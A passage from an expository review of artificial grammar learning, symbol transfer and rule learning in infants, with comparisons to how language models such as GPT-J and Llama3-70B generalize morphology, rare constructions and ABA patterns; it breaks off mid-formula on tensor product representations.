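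A person can also do well on this test without noticing any symmetry, just by learning that a ze follows a ping five places later, and a ping follows a ze. Ling, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Fluency Expresses Implicit Knowledge of Tonal Symmetry*, concede that such associations would have been enough in the study that introduced these materials. They also cite a simulation in which a simple recurrent network learned a similar pattern in musical notes from fixed associations across four tones.

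Ling and colleagues therefore looked for a side effect of perceiving symmetry. People process visual symmetry quickly, so if they hear the tones as symmetrical, they should respond more quickly to the second half. Volunteers listened to symmetrical strings and then identified the tone of each syllable in new strings as fast as they could. They were faster in the second half when the string was symmetrical, and symmetry had a larger effect there than chunk strength did. The argument holds only if associations have little effect on speed, and the researchers acknowledge that chunks speed people up in some other tasks. Testing people on strings of a new length would be more direct, since the matching syllable would no longer be five places away.

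Other experiments have found no learning of patterns that span a distance. In *Is implicit learning spared in amnesia?*, Channon and colleagues (2002) used a grammar much like the order-preserving one with paired letters that Alamia and colleagues gave to people and networks. They varied the rule and the frequency of fragments separately in the test, and neither the amnesic patients nor the control group showed any sign of learning the rule. Ling and colleagues suggest that failures of this kind may occur because such rules are arbitrary, whereas symmetry is useful to a perceptual system. If so, people may be able to learn a few kinds of abstract pattern from exposure, though the evidence for even those consists of a few small effects.

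### Rules and stored words in a language model

English turns *available* into *availability* and *selfish* into *selfishness*. A language model that does the same with invented words may have a rule for each ending, or it may work by analogy with similar words it has stored. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) tests these two explanations on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, chosen because its training text is public.

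This let them fit two much simpler programs to words from the same text. One works out rules, such as adding -ity to adjectives in -tive, and applies whichever matching rule has been most accurate. The other stores the words instead of working out rules. It adds up how similar a new adjective is to the stored adjectives that take each ending, and picks the ending with the larger total.

The researchers then invented 200 adjectives, fifty for each of four endings. For adjectives in -able and -ish, both programs gave the same answers and GPT-J nearly always matched them, so those adjectives could not show which program better explained GPT-J's answers. Adjectives in -ive and -ous are less regular. For the invented adjective *pepulative*, the rule program chose *pepulativity*. The program with stored words chose *pepulativeness* if it counted every occurrence of a word, mainly because the similar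 word *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training text and *manipulativity* only 26 times. GPT-J also preferred *pepulativeness*.

The best version of the stored-word program agreed with GPT-J on 70% of the -ous adjectives, and the best version of the rule program on 66%. For the -ive adjectives the figures were 69% and 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would agree 50% of the time, so neither program comes close to explaining all of GPT-J's choices, and the stored-word program has only a slight advantage over this particular set of rules.

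Word frequency provides better evidence. A rule that adds -ness to every adjective in -ish should work as well for rare words as for common ones. Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives for which only one of the two possible nouns occurs in the training text, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the alternative. The preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for nouns that occurred ten times or fewer. This held for all ten endings they tested, including very regular ones like -ish and -less. The model evidently stores individual words, including ones that a rule could produce. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules for any of these endings, but that goes a little too far, because a model with both a rule and stored words could show the same effect.

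People seem to use examples differently from GPT-J. When 22 native English speakers judged the invented adjectives, the program that best matched their choices stored words but counted each one once, however common it was. *Manipulativeness* apparently influenced these speakers no more than any other word in -ness, whereas its influence in GPT-J was proportional to its many occurrences. Boucher and Dienes found a similar contrast between people and recurrent networks.

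For -ive adjectives, the program that counted each word once matched the speakers' majority choice 76% of the time, GPT-J 63% and GPT-4 44%. The comparison with GPT-4 is less exact, because the researchers could not measure its probabilities and had to prompt it to choose a noun instead. Both models are several years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Removing a construction from the training text

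Psychologists use invented grammars partly because they can't control what people have read before the experiment. With language models, researchers can delete something from the training text, train a new model on the rest and test whether it still learns what they deleted.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days". These are odd because *a* normally goes with a singular noun and the number normally comes before the adjective. They trained small transformers on 100 million words, an amount a person could plausibly encounter. Only 2,448 sentences, about 0.02% of the total, contained such a phrase.

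To test a model, they compared each of 2,027 new phrases with four faulty versions. For "a beautiful five days" these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A phrase made up of common words will tend to be more probable whatever the order, so they corrected for this:

score = (1/length) × log [ p(phrase, given the words before it) / p(phrase, from word frequencies alone) ]

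The model got an item right only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four faulty ones. Treating the comparisons as four coin flips gives a chance level of (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%.

The transformers got about 70% right. Programs that predicted each word from just the one or three words before it got 0%, so the frequencies of short fragments are not enough for this test. Misra and Mahowald then removed all 2,448 sentences and trained new models, which still got 47% right. Because their search may have missed a few examples, they tested whether a few could make a difference by planting 300 phrases in a wrong order in the training text of other models. The planted phrases had almost no effect.

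Another comparison suggests that the rest of English helped the models learn the construction. The researchers replaced the genuine phrases in the training text with versions in an impossible order, like "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this text got about 43% right on the genuine construction, which they had not seen, compared with 37% on the impossible order they were trained on.

Some of the help came from related phrases and sentences. When the training text also lacked phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", in which a plural measure counts as a single thing, the models gave lower scores to the missing construction. Removing a larger amount of unrelated text lowered the scores less. Misra and Mahowald cite other experiments of this kind, including one by Patil and colleagues that found evidence of generalization on standard tests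 of syntax.

These experiments show that the models did more than memorize the construction. They don't show that the models learned a rule, because "a few days" could serve as a stored example for "a beautiful five days", much as *manipulativeness* may have done for *pepulativeness*. The models also relied in part on a quite shallow cue, which words tend to be neighbours, as Perruchet and Pacteau's students did with letters. In the training text, adjectives follow *a* or *an* about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, and when Misra and Mahowald evened this out, the scores for the missing construction fell substantially.

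## Transfer to new symbols

Knowing which letters tend to be neighbours doesn't directly help if all the letters change. A person who has studied MSSVS has never seen any of the pairs in BDDCD, which is the same string in new letters. If they can still tell well-formed strings from ill-formed ones, they seem to have learned something about the structure that doesn't depend on the letters.

### From letters to melodies

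Arthur Reber first tried this in 1969, although he measured how easily people memorized strings, not how well they sorted them. People who had memorized strings from a grammar found it easier to memorize more strings from the same grammar. *Artificial Grammar Learning and the Transfer of Sequential Dependencies* (Tunney, 1999) reports that they kept this advantage when Reber changed the letters but not when he changed the grammar. Reber concluded that people learn "abstract structures to which a particular set of symbols are assigned".

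Altmann, Dienes and Goode went further in 1995 by testing whether people could transfer what they had learned from sight to hearing. *The Transfer of Implicit Knowledge Across Domains* (Dienes, Altmann and colleagues, 1995) describes the design. The letters M, T, V, R and X corresponded to the notes c, d, g, e and a, so every string of letters was also a short melody. Half the participants memorized twenty well-formed strings, and the other half memorized melodies. Everyone then judged new strings and new melodies. Nobody told them which note went with which letter, or whether their answers were right.

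People who had studied letters got 56% of the melodies right, and people who had studied melodies got 54% of the letter strings right. Untrained people got 49% and 50%, respectively. These differences are small, but they were larger in further experiments with another grammar. People who had listened to nonsense syllables got 58% right when judging sequences of unusual graphic symbols, against 47% for a control group. People who had studied the symbols got 64.5% right when judging written syllables, against 49.4% for a control group. Those tested on the symbols they had studied got 70.7% right.

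Changing the symbols therefore lowers accuracy, perhaps because people have to work out which new symbol corresponds to which old one. Dienes and Altmann (1997), in *Transfer of implicit knowledge across domains*, removed that difficulty by using coloured squares and the names of the same colours. Forty-eight volunteers averaged 67% correct when the test used the same kind of item as training and 63% when it used the other kind. Since they already knew which name went with which colour, the drop suggests that some of what they learned must have been about how the sequences looked. The drop was much larger between letters and colours, which have no obvious connection. People got about 74% right without a change and 55 to 58% with one.

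Memory for letter groups did not seem to explain any of this transfer, because the old and new sequences share no groups. Perruchet and Pacteau had argued that people pass the ordinary test by remembering pairs, but in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar* (1991) they allowed that transfer tasks may reveal some genuine abstraction. Knowlton and Squire also found transfer in patients with amnesia, who did poorly when asked directly which letter groups they had seen. Transfer therefore probably doesn't require deliberate recall of those groups.

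Redington and Chater argued that many of the experiments might not have shown transfer, and that even real transfer would not require abstract knowledge.

### What untrained people can do

Transfer scores are typically between 55 and 60%, and untrained people have sometimes done just as well on the ordinary test. Besides the 56 and 57% mentioned in the first section, Redington and Chater cite an unpublished score of 60% that Dienes had observed. Dulany, whose untrained participants got the 56%, suggested that they may have favoured strings such as MTV and MTM because they recognized them from television. (MTM stood for Mary Tyler Moore.)

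The test itself also contains clues. In the standard set of fifty test strings, all 25 well-formed strings begin with M or V, and so do 17 of the 25 ill-formed ones. The other eight look unusual to an attentive participant. A person who rejected those eight and guessed at the remaining 42 would get 29 right on average, or 58%. Untrained people seem to notice them, since six of the eight were among the ten ill-formed strings that Redington and Chater's untrained participants found easiest to reject. Beesley and colleagues' *Syntactic transfer in artificial grammar learning* points to another possible clue, that well-formed strings are likely to vary less than ill-formed ones because they all share a structure.

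Someone trained on the old letters can score 58% on new ones by knowing only one rule, that the first two letters differ. No well-formed string in this grammar begins with a doubled letter, but four of the ill-formed test strings do. Rejecting those four and accepting everything else gives 29 right answers out of 50. The rule applies to any letters, so it is abstract in Reber's sense, but it is a tiny part of the grammar.

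An untrained control group is a useful but imperfect baseline. People who have studied nothing have little reason to examine the strings carefully, so they may do worse than they could. Rolf Reber and Perruchet (2003) found in *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* that untrained groups had biases that trained groups did not, and that people who had studied random strings had fewer of them. Subtracting an untrained group's score therefore doesn't isolate what the trained group learned.

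A better method is to train two groups on different grammars and give both the same test, in which half the strings come from each grammar. A string that is well-formed for one group is ill-formed for the other. If everyone likes strings that begin with a certain letter, this raises one group's score and lowers the other's. Dienes and Altmann used this design for their experiments with colours, so a preference shared by both groups can't explain their results.

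Redington and Chater themselves concluded that transfer is probably real. The experiments by Altmann and his colleagues had reasonable controls, as did one by St. John and Shanks, in which people got 59% right with new letters and a control group got 51%. But Redington and Chater dismissed several other experiments, including some with scores only slightly above 50% and no control group.

### Translating fragments at the test

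Brooks and Vokey proposed in 1991 that people can transfer what they learned to new symbols without abstract rules, by remembering whole strings and looking for analogies. A person who sees BDCCCB may be reminded of MTVVVM, because both begin and end with the same letter and have another letter three times in a row. The person has to remember MTVVVM well enough to compare it with the new string, but doesn't need to have noticed the pattern when they studied it.

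Knowlton and Squire's evidence against whole-string memory came from a test in the original letters, so people might still use whole strings for transfer. Redington and Chater showed that people don't have to, because letter groups are enough. They tried fifteen simple programs, most of which stored only pairs or triples. One of them works as follows:

1. During training, store every triple of letters that occurs, and which pairs of letters begin a string.
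2. For each test string, try every way of replacing the new letters with old ones. Each new letter must stand for one old letter throughout the string, and two new letters can't stand for the same old one.
3. If at least one replacement produces a string that contains only stored triples and begins with a stored pair, count the string as good. Otherwise count it as bad.

The program also uses the fact that half the test strings are well-formed. If it has counted more or fewer than half as well-formed, it makes up the difference by guessing.

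Suppose the training strings are MSSVS, MSVRX and VXVS. The program stores the triples MSS, SSV, SVS, MSV, SVR, VRX, VXV and XVS, and the opening pairs MS and VX. It then receives BDCD, which is MSVS in new letters. The triple DCD begins and ends with the same letter, so it can only be SVS or VXV. If it is VXV, BDC must stand for a triple ending in VX, and none is stored. If it is SVS, BDC must stand for a triple ending in SV, which leaves SSV and MSV. SSV is ruled out because B and D are different letters, but MSV fits, and MS is a stored opening. The program accepts the string, and has also matched B to M, D to S and C to V.

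The ill-formed MSVV becomes BDCC. The only stored triple that ends in a doubled letter is MSS, so D must stand for M and C for S. BDC would then have to be a triple ending in MS, and none is stored, so the program rejects the string. A program that stored only pairs would accept it, because BDCC could stand for XVSS, and XV, VS and SS all occurred in training. Pairs allow too many replacements, so they are nearly useless for transfer even though they are enough for the ordinary test.

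Redington and Chater applied the programs to the strings from earlier experiments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In Whittlesea and Dorken's experiment, the letters changed again for every test string.

| Experiment | People, same symbols | People, new symbols | Triples and openings, same symbols | Triples and openings, new symbols | Pairs only, new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
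| Brooks and Vokey | 60 | 56 | 68 | 69 | 50 |
| Whittlesea and Dorken | 59 | 53 | 71 | 54 | 50 |
| St. John and Shanks | 60 | 59 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Altmann and colleagues, letters and melodies | 58 | 55 | 89 | 63 | 51 |
| Altmann and colleagues, spoken syllables to symbols | – | 58 | 81 | 70 | 53 |
| Altmann and colleagues, symbols to written syllables | 71 | 65 | 83 | 59 | 52 |

With new symbols, the program with triples scored higher than people in five of the six experiments. In the sixth, which had the largest effect Altmann and his colleagues found, people scored 65% and none of the programs that store fragments scored more than 59%.

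The program also does far better than people when the symbols stay the same. Redington and Chater suggest that people may store only some of the triples. But a program that stored few enough to fall from 90% to 60% would presumably do worse on new symbols too, and the gap between its two scores might still not match people's. Tunney similarly objects that versions which match people on the original symbols do too poorly on new ones. One version matches people's 58% on the letters and melodies but gets only 50% after the change, where people get 55%. The programs are therefore poor models of what people do, though they weren't meant to be good ones. They show that a score of 60% in new letters is possible without any abstract knowledge from training.

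The program starts over with every string. If the same replacement holds for the whole test, a person can do better by combining clues from different strings. Redington and Chater give an example in which someone remembers only that the training strings began with MS, MV or VX. The first three test strings are JDHBHF, BFHHHH and JBHFJ. Two different letters follow an opening J, so J must be M. B follows J and can also begin a string, so B is V. F follows an opening B, so F is X. D is the other letter that follows an opening J, so D is S, and H must be R, the only letter left. This reasoning would fail if one of the three strings had an ill-formed opening, but most test strings don't, and a person could notice the mistake from later strings.

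None of this explains Reber's original result, because the programs judge strings and nothing in them would make strings in new letters easier to memorize. In a one-page paper, *Randomly Changing Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Redington and Chater (1996) called his 1969 experiment the only unequivocal evidence for abstract knowledge and said they were trying to repeat it or show that it was wrong. In *The Role of Prior Experience in Language Acquisition*, Lany, Gómez and Gerken (2007) found something similar to Reber's result. They exposed people to an artificial language in which words of one type preceded words of a second type, and words of a third type preceded words of a fourth. This helped the participants learn a language with the same structure and a different vocabulary more quickly.

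### Repeated letters or the order of letters

Both the analogy and the program with triples depend heavily on repeated letters. A person can see the pattern of repeats in BDCCCB immediately. But MSVRX has no repeats, so in new letters it looks like any other string of five different letters. To judge it, a person first has to work out from other strings which new letter stands for which old one.

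Gómez, Gerken and Schvaneveldt (2000), in *The basis of transfer in artificial grammar learning*, tested this by training people on grammars with and without repeated elements. People learned a good deal about which elements could follow which in both kinds of grammar, as long as the vocabulary stayed the same. When it changed, only the people whose grammar had repeats showed any transfer. Tunney notes that in one experiment, where a third of the sequences contained repeats, those were the only sequences people could sort in the new vocabulary. He adds that transfer may have been harder because the grammar was larger than usual and the errors in the ill-formed sequences were not in noticeable places.

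Altmann and his colleagues found the opposite in 1995. In their experiment with spoken syllables and symbols, 43% of the test sequences contained no repeats, and people sorted these as accurately as the rest. That suggested people had worked out a mapping between the syllables and the symbols, although they couldn't say what it was.

However, only two of the symbols in this grammar can begin a sequence, and they never appear anywhere else. About a third of the ill-formed sequences broke this rule. In *The Transfer Effect in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Tunney and Altmann (1999) repeated one of the 1995 experiments and found that people relied on a single cue to reject some of the ill-formed sequences. Tunney's thesis, on which the article draws, identifies this cue as a wrong first symbol. When Tunney and Altmann removed it, people could no longer sort the sequences in the new vocabulary,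 which helped overturn the best evidence for Altmann's earlier conclusion.

Tunney and Altmann (2001), in *Two modes of transfer in artificial grammar learning*, later made sequences in which people could only transfer by using the order of different elements, and this time they did. They did worse when the researchers changed how often the elements occurred, as one would expect if people match old and new symbols partly by their frequency. The same kind of change had little effect on transfer based on repeats. Tunney also found that when a language contained repeats, people didn't use the order of the other elements. That could be why Gómez and her colleagues found no sign of transfer based on order in their experiment with a mixture of sequences, though it can't explain why people failed to transfer in a grammar that had no repeats.

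People can probably transfer both kinds of knowledge, but repeats are much easier to transfer. Even infants can recognize simple patterns of repeats in new syllables, as the next section describes. Most of the older transfer experiments used grammars with many repeats and did not test the two kinds of knowledge separately, so they are weak evidence that people learned anything about the grammar besides its repeats.

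Whittlesea and Dorken ran a cleaner test for repeats by changing the letters for every string, so that nobody could build up a mapping. Participants got only 53% right, and there was no control group. Redington and Chater reported better results with controls, but according to Tunney, they withdrew the data after finding errors in their software.

### A network that learns only the mapping

The programs described above keep fragments and do all the translation at the test. Dienes, Altmann and Gao (1999), in *Mapping across domains without feedback*, proposed a different division of the work. They gave Elman's simple recurrent network separate inputs and outputs for two sets of symbols. In simplified form, it computes:

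prediction = Out · core(In · symbol)

The core is the part that keeps a trace of earlier items. "In" is a table of weights that turns a symbol into a code the core can use, and "Out" turns the core's result into a prediction of the next symbol. Each set of symbols has its own In and Out, but all sets share one core.

Suppose the network first learns sequences of syllables. Training adjusts the core and the syllables' In and Out until the predictions are good. The researchers then freeze the core and present sequences of graphic symbols, whose In and Out start with random weights. The network predicts each symbol from the ones before it, and each error changes only the new In and Out. It can go through the same sequence several times before moving on to the next. If it predicts the symbols well on the last pass, it classifies the sequence as well-formed.

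At first the predictions are useless. But the frozen core has learned, for example, that some items can only begin a sequence and that others tend to follow them. The errors are smallest when the new symbols take on the roles the core has already learned. Dienes and colleagues report that the network worked out part of the correct mapping over the first dozen or so test sequences, even though some of them were ill-formed and nobody told it which. Networks trained on the right grammar scored up to ten percentage points higher than networks trained on a different one. Like people in the 1995 experiments, they kept about 70% of the advantage they had with the original symbols.

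The network treats repeated elements like any others, so it should also transfer a grammar without repeats. Tunney and Altmann's 2001 experiment supports this prediction, but the experiments of Gómez and her colleagues count against it.

### When the abstraction happens

Redington and Chater distinguish knowledge that is abstract from knowledge that is merely "abstractable". A person who remembers MSSSSV letter by letter can work out that it contains the same letter four times in a row, but may not do so until a test in new letters gives them a reason to. Someone who worked out the pattern during training could get the same score, so success on new material doesn't show when the abstraction happened.

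They suggest three kinds of evidence that might show people learned the pattern rather than just storing examples. People could describe the pattern, though they might work it out only when asked. Researchers could use an indirect test that gives people no reason to look for a pattern, which is why the result on memorizing matters so much. Researchers could also argue that storing every example and comparing them all each time would take too much memory and effort. This argument is fairly persuasive for the past tense of English verbs, because speakers hear an enormous number of them, but it is weak for twenty short strings.

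The mapping network falls between the two possibilities. During training, it learns how the sequences are organized, but it can't apply that knowledge to new symbols until it has learned their In and Out at the test.

Suppose a language model is fine-tuned on strings of M, S, V, R and X, and then correctly sorts strings of B, D, C, F and G. Its weights may hold the structure in a form that works with any letters. Or they may hold fragments in the old letters, which the model translates as it reads the prompt, much as the person Redington and Chater describe worked out that J was M. If the prompt also includes the training strings, the model's success is even weaker evidence of what it had learned beforehand. Induction heads make it harder to tell these two explanations apart, because they work with any symbols but contain nothing about this grammar until the prompt supplies some strings.

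The difference affects when someone can rely on the model. If it works out a mapping from the test strings, it needs enough of them, so it may fail on the first string in a prompt and do well on the twentieth. If it relies on repeats, it should do as well on the first string as on the last, but it will fail on strings without repeats. Researchers can separate these possibilities by giving each string in a new conversation, changing the letters every time, and scoring strings with and without repeats separately. They can also train two copies of the model on different grammars and give both the same test, so that a general preference for certain strings cancels out. This is especially important with the standard grammar, because Redington and Chater's article lists all its usual training and test strings and may well be in a model's training data.

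Invented adjectives such as *pepulative* still resemble words in GPT-J's training text, which helps the model. A test that changes every symbol removes this help, but the model must then also work out which new symbols correspond to which old ones, so a failure could mean only that it didn't find the mapping. Changing the length of the strings instead avoids the need for a mapping. *A Simulation Study of Cross-Length Transfer of Non-Adjacent Dependencies* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jiang and Guan in which people learned a rule connecting the tones in one half of a sequence to those in the other, and applied it to sequences of a new length.

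Researchers could copy the mapping network's design to test whether a language model had abstracted the structure before it saw the new symbols. They would train one copy of a model on the grammar and another on a different grammar, then freeze all their weights except those that convert tokens to and from the model's internal code. They would then train those remaining weights on strings from the first grammar written in new symbols. If the first copy learned to predict these strings from fewer examples than the second, its frozen weights must already have contained something about the grammar that did not depend on the old symbols.

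## Rules that apply to any item

When people transferred what they had learned to new letters, they relied mostly on repeats. The simplest patterns of repeats have three items, such as ABA (*ga ti ga*) and ABB (*ga ti ti*). A and B are variables, placeholders that any item can fill, just as x can be any number in y = x + 2. A learner who has the ABA rule can complete *wo fe* with *wo* without having heard either syllable before, which a learner who has only stored examples can't do.

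The psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues argued in 1999 that infants can learn such rules and that the most popular neural networks of the time could not.

### Infants and three-syllable sentences

In their first experiment, sixteen seven-month-olds listened to about two minutes of synthetic speech. Half of them heard sixteen ABA sentences, such as *ga ti ga* and *li na li*, three times each. The other half heard ABB sentences made from the same syllables. The test sentences, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*, contained only new syllables, so transitional probabilities could not help the infants. The researchers measured attention with a flashing light, as Saffran and her colleagues had.

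| Experiment | Patterns | Seconds of looking, familiar pattern | Seconds of looking, other pattern | Infants who looked longer for the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 | 9.0 | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, different syllables | 5.6 | 7.35 | 15 of 16 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 6.4 | 8.5 | 16 of 16 |

The vocal cords vibrate for the *g* in *ga* but not for the *t* in *ti*, and *wo fe wo* has the same alternation, so infants in the first experiment could have learned that alternation instead of the rule. The second experiment ruled this out by using only training consonants that are pronounced with the vocal cords vibrating.

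The infants might also have noticed only that ABB sentences contain a doubled syllable and ABA sentences don't. Both patterns in the third experiment contain one, so that cue could not distinguish them, but the researchers acknowledged that an infant who attended only to the last two syllables could still tell them apart.

They concluded that infants have at least two ways of learning, one that tracks statistics and one that works with variables.

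### Why a network might fail

Marcus and his colleagues also tested the usual form of the simple recurrent network, which has separate units for each syllable. The input unit for *wo* is never active while the network trains on *ga ti ga* and *li na li*, so the weights leading from it keep their random starting values. *Wo* is also never the next syllable in training, so every correction pushes the output unit's prediction for *wo* towards zero. Even after thousands of ABA sentences, the network has not learned to predict *wo* after *wo fe*.

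The input could instead describe each syllable by its sounds, for example by whether the vocal cords vibrate. The network could then handle new syllables whose sounds combine in familiar ways. But this would not explain the second experiment, in which the training sentences gave no information about the relevant combinations.

Several researchers replied with networks that could tell the patterns apart. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman assumed that infants already had relevant experience before the experiment, so they first trained a recurrent network on many syllables to report whether each was the same as the one before. They then trained it on the infants' sentences, after which it could distinguish the patterns in new syllables. Marcus answered that the training signal in the first stage already contained the rule, because something had to compare the syllables and supply the correct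 answer.

Michiro Negishi described syllables with graded quantities instead of separate units. A unit that can take any value can pass on a value it has never had before, much as a calculator can copy any number. Marcus replied that such a unit is itself a variable. Michael Gasser and Eliana Colunga built in units that respond to sameness and difference. This doesn't contradict Marcus either, since he and his colleagues had written that the problem lay with the popular designs, not with neural networks in general, and had cited a network that represented variables explicitly.

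The network of Dienes, Altmann and Gao is harder to dismiss. It keeps its core fixed and learns only how new symbols map onto it. Marcus and his colleagues objected that an early version needed examples of acceptable sentences in the new vocabulary, which the infants did not get. But the later version can adjust to a test sequence without being told whether it is acceptable, and the infants heard each test sentence repeatedly.

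Much of this dispute was about what counts as having a variable. Both sides could accept that a network needs a way to compare items that doesn't depend on which items they are. They disagreed about whether a network could acquire this through ordinary learning or had to start with it, and small networks with hand-picked training could not settle that.

### Larger experiments with infants

In later experiments, Marcus and colleagues (2007) found that infants learned the patterns from speech but not from tones, instrument sounds or animal noises. Infants who first heard a pattern in speech could then recognize it in the other sounds. If the infants had rules, those rules did not simply apply to whatever they heard.

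*The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 20 papers in a meta-analysis and added a new experiment. Infants were most likely to learn from material that was meaningful to them, such as speech. The researchers also raised the possibility that the published successes partly reflect noise and bias, because most infant experiments are small and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

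Two large replications make that worry much more serious. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, closely repeated the original experiment, using its recordings, with 96 infants in four laboratories. They found no effect. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser and colleagues, 2025) tested 839 infants between five and twelve months old in 30 laboratories, following a plan submitted for review beforehand. Again the infants did not look longer for either kind of sentence, and the statistical analysis strongly favoured no effect over the effect Marcus and his colleagues had reported. Age, growing up with several languages and the method of testing made no significant difference. Only one of the 31 samples showed any evidence of rule learning. A follow-up, *Brief Report*, tested 86 of the infants twice, six months apart, and also found no evidence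 of rule learning.

So the looking-time experiments no longer give good reason to think that seven-month-olds learn these rules in two minutes. They may still do so, since looking time is an indirect measure, and experiments that measure blood flow in the brain have found more consistent responses to regularities in speech. Marcus's argument about networks is unaffected, because it never depended on the learner's age. Any adult who understands ABA can apply it to *wo fe*, and a network that can't do this lacks an ability people have.

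### How a language model completes ABA

Large language models can do it, at least with familiar words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, two examples of a pattern and the start of a third:

lamp frog lamp

cup tree cup

road moon …

Each of the 2,000 prompts used words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The model completed 95% of them correctly. Memory for particular words can't explain this, because *moon* is no more likely to precede *road* in these prompts than to precede any other word.

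The researchers then looked inside the model and found three kinds of attention heads, which work one after another:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare each word with the earlier words in its example. At the second *lamp*, they find a match in first place. They take from it mainly its place in the example, and little about the word itself. The result is roughly a code for "same as the first", and the second *cup* gets nearly the same code.
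2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the point where the answer is due. They gather the codes from the last word of each example and predict that the next word will have the same code.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads use the predicted code to find the right word in the unfinished example. For "same as the first", they bring forward *road*.

The second stage resembles ordinary induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence of tokens, but it continues a sequence of codes. Different heads perform the two tasks, and the scores used to identify ordinary and symbolic induction heads were almost uncorrelated (0.13).

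To test whether these codes really control the answer, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this one:

| | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp frog lamp | cup tree cup | road moon | road |
| ABB | frog lamp lamp | tree cup cup | moon road | road |

Both prompts have the same correct answer, and their examples end with the same words. The researchers took one head's output from the ABB prompt and substituted it for the same head's output on the ABA prompt. If the head passes on a word, the model should still answer *road*. If it passes on the code "same as the second", the model should favour *moon*, which is wrong for both prompts.

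They measured how far the model's scores shifted from *road* towards *moon*. If the model originally gave *road* 12 and *moon* 7, and gave them 9 and 10 after the swap, then *moon* went from 5 behind to 1 ahead, an effect of 6. Large effects occurred where expected, in early layers at the last word of each example and in middle layers at the point where the answer was due.

The researchers tested retrieval heads differently, because these heads should pass on the word itself. They kept the rule the same and reversed only the two words in the unfinished example. Swapping head outputs in later layers between the two prompts changed the answer, as the three-stage account predicts.

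If intervening on a head changes the model's answer, the head can influence that answer, but the model might not need it to answer correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore switched off the heads with the largest effects, one after another, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to do this to nearly all of the model's heads to get the same result.

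These tests are unusually direct and give good evidence that the model uses something like a variable. However, the researchers ran the swaps on only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the tests explain only its successes. The codes were similar for different words in the same role, but they were not completely abstract, because they kept some information about the words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

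They later tested 13 models from four families and found similar mechanisms in every family except GPT-2, an older one that did poorly on the task. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tracked the three stages as the number of examples in the prompt grew. The heads were already working when the model still got most answers wrong, and the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. When the prompt had a single example, inserting internal activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88%.

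This partly answers the question of when abstraction happens. The model's weights already contain a general procedure for finding patterns of repeats, and the examples in the prompt determine which pattern it applies. A model that completes *road moon* correctly is therefore relying on an enormous amount of earlier practice with text, which is closer to what Seidenberg and Elman assumed. It has not learned ABA from two examples in the way the infants were supposed to have learned it from two minutes of speech.

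### Whether variables appear by default

Networks can represent variables. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky and colleagues (2025) designed a language for symbolic programs that they could translate directly into a kind of transformer. The language can in principle express any computation. But they designed these networks themselves, and their result doesn't show whether training would produce one.

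Li and Webb (2026) studied that question in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Webb had also worked on the Llama study). They trained transformers from scratch on only short ABA and ABB problems, each with one complete example and one unfinished one. To find out whether a network used a code for the rule, they replaced its internal code for "same as the first" with its code for "same as the second", or the reverse. They then measured the flip rate, which is the proportion of answers that changed to the one the other rule would give.

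With only 200 different training problems, the flip rate was near zero, and the networks failed on new problems. With 100,000 problems, the flip rate was 100%. It also rose with the number of different tokens, from zero with 50 tokens to 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more.

The networks with 100 tokens solved new problems correctly but hardly used a code for the rule. They used another method, which Li and Webb think relied on simple statistics of the tokens. Training with ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. Training for much longer on the original two rules also eventually produced a sharp rise.

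The design of the network mattered much less. The researchers removed several transformer features that seem useful for working with symbols, and the flip rate stayed high. Even a plain feedforward network without attention reached 100%, though it took about twice as long to train. This counts against the idea that networks need special built-in machinery for variables.

It also shows that variables don't appear by default. Training favours whatever reduces errors, so if a simpler method does that, the network may never need a variable. Correct answers to new problems of the same kind don't reveal which method the network uses. These results only partly apply to large models, though. Li and Webb's networks developed the first of the three stages found in Llama, but they applied the rule by a different method and were trained on far simpler material than ordinary text.

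### Words and their roles

Sentences need another kind of variable, for roles such as subject and object. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a reader has to know which animal is the subject and which is the object. Language models store words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. If *cats* is (3, 1) and *dogs* is (1, 2), adding the two vectors gives (4, 3) for both sentences, so the sum doesn't show which animal is the subject.

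The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, called the tensor product representation. It gives each role a vector as well, and multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. If the subject's role is (1, 0) and the object's is (0, 1), the sums for the two nouns are:

| | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
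| Dogs chase cats | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |

In general, the role vectors are less tidy and the columns are mixed together, but the words can still be recovered. The whole code is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

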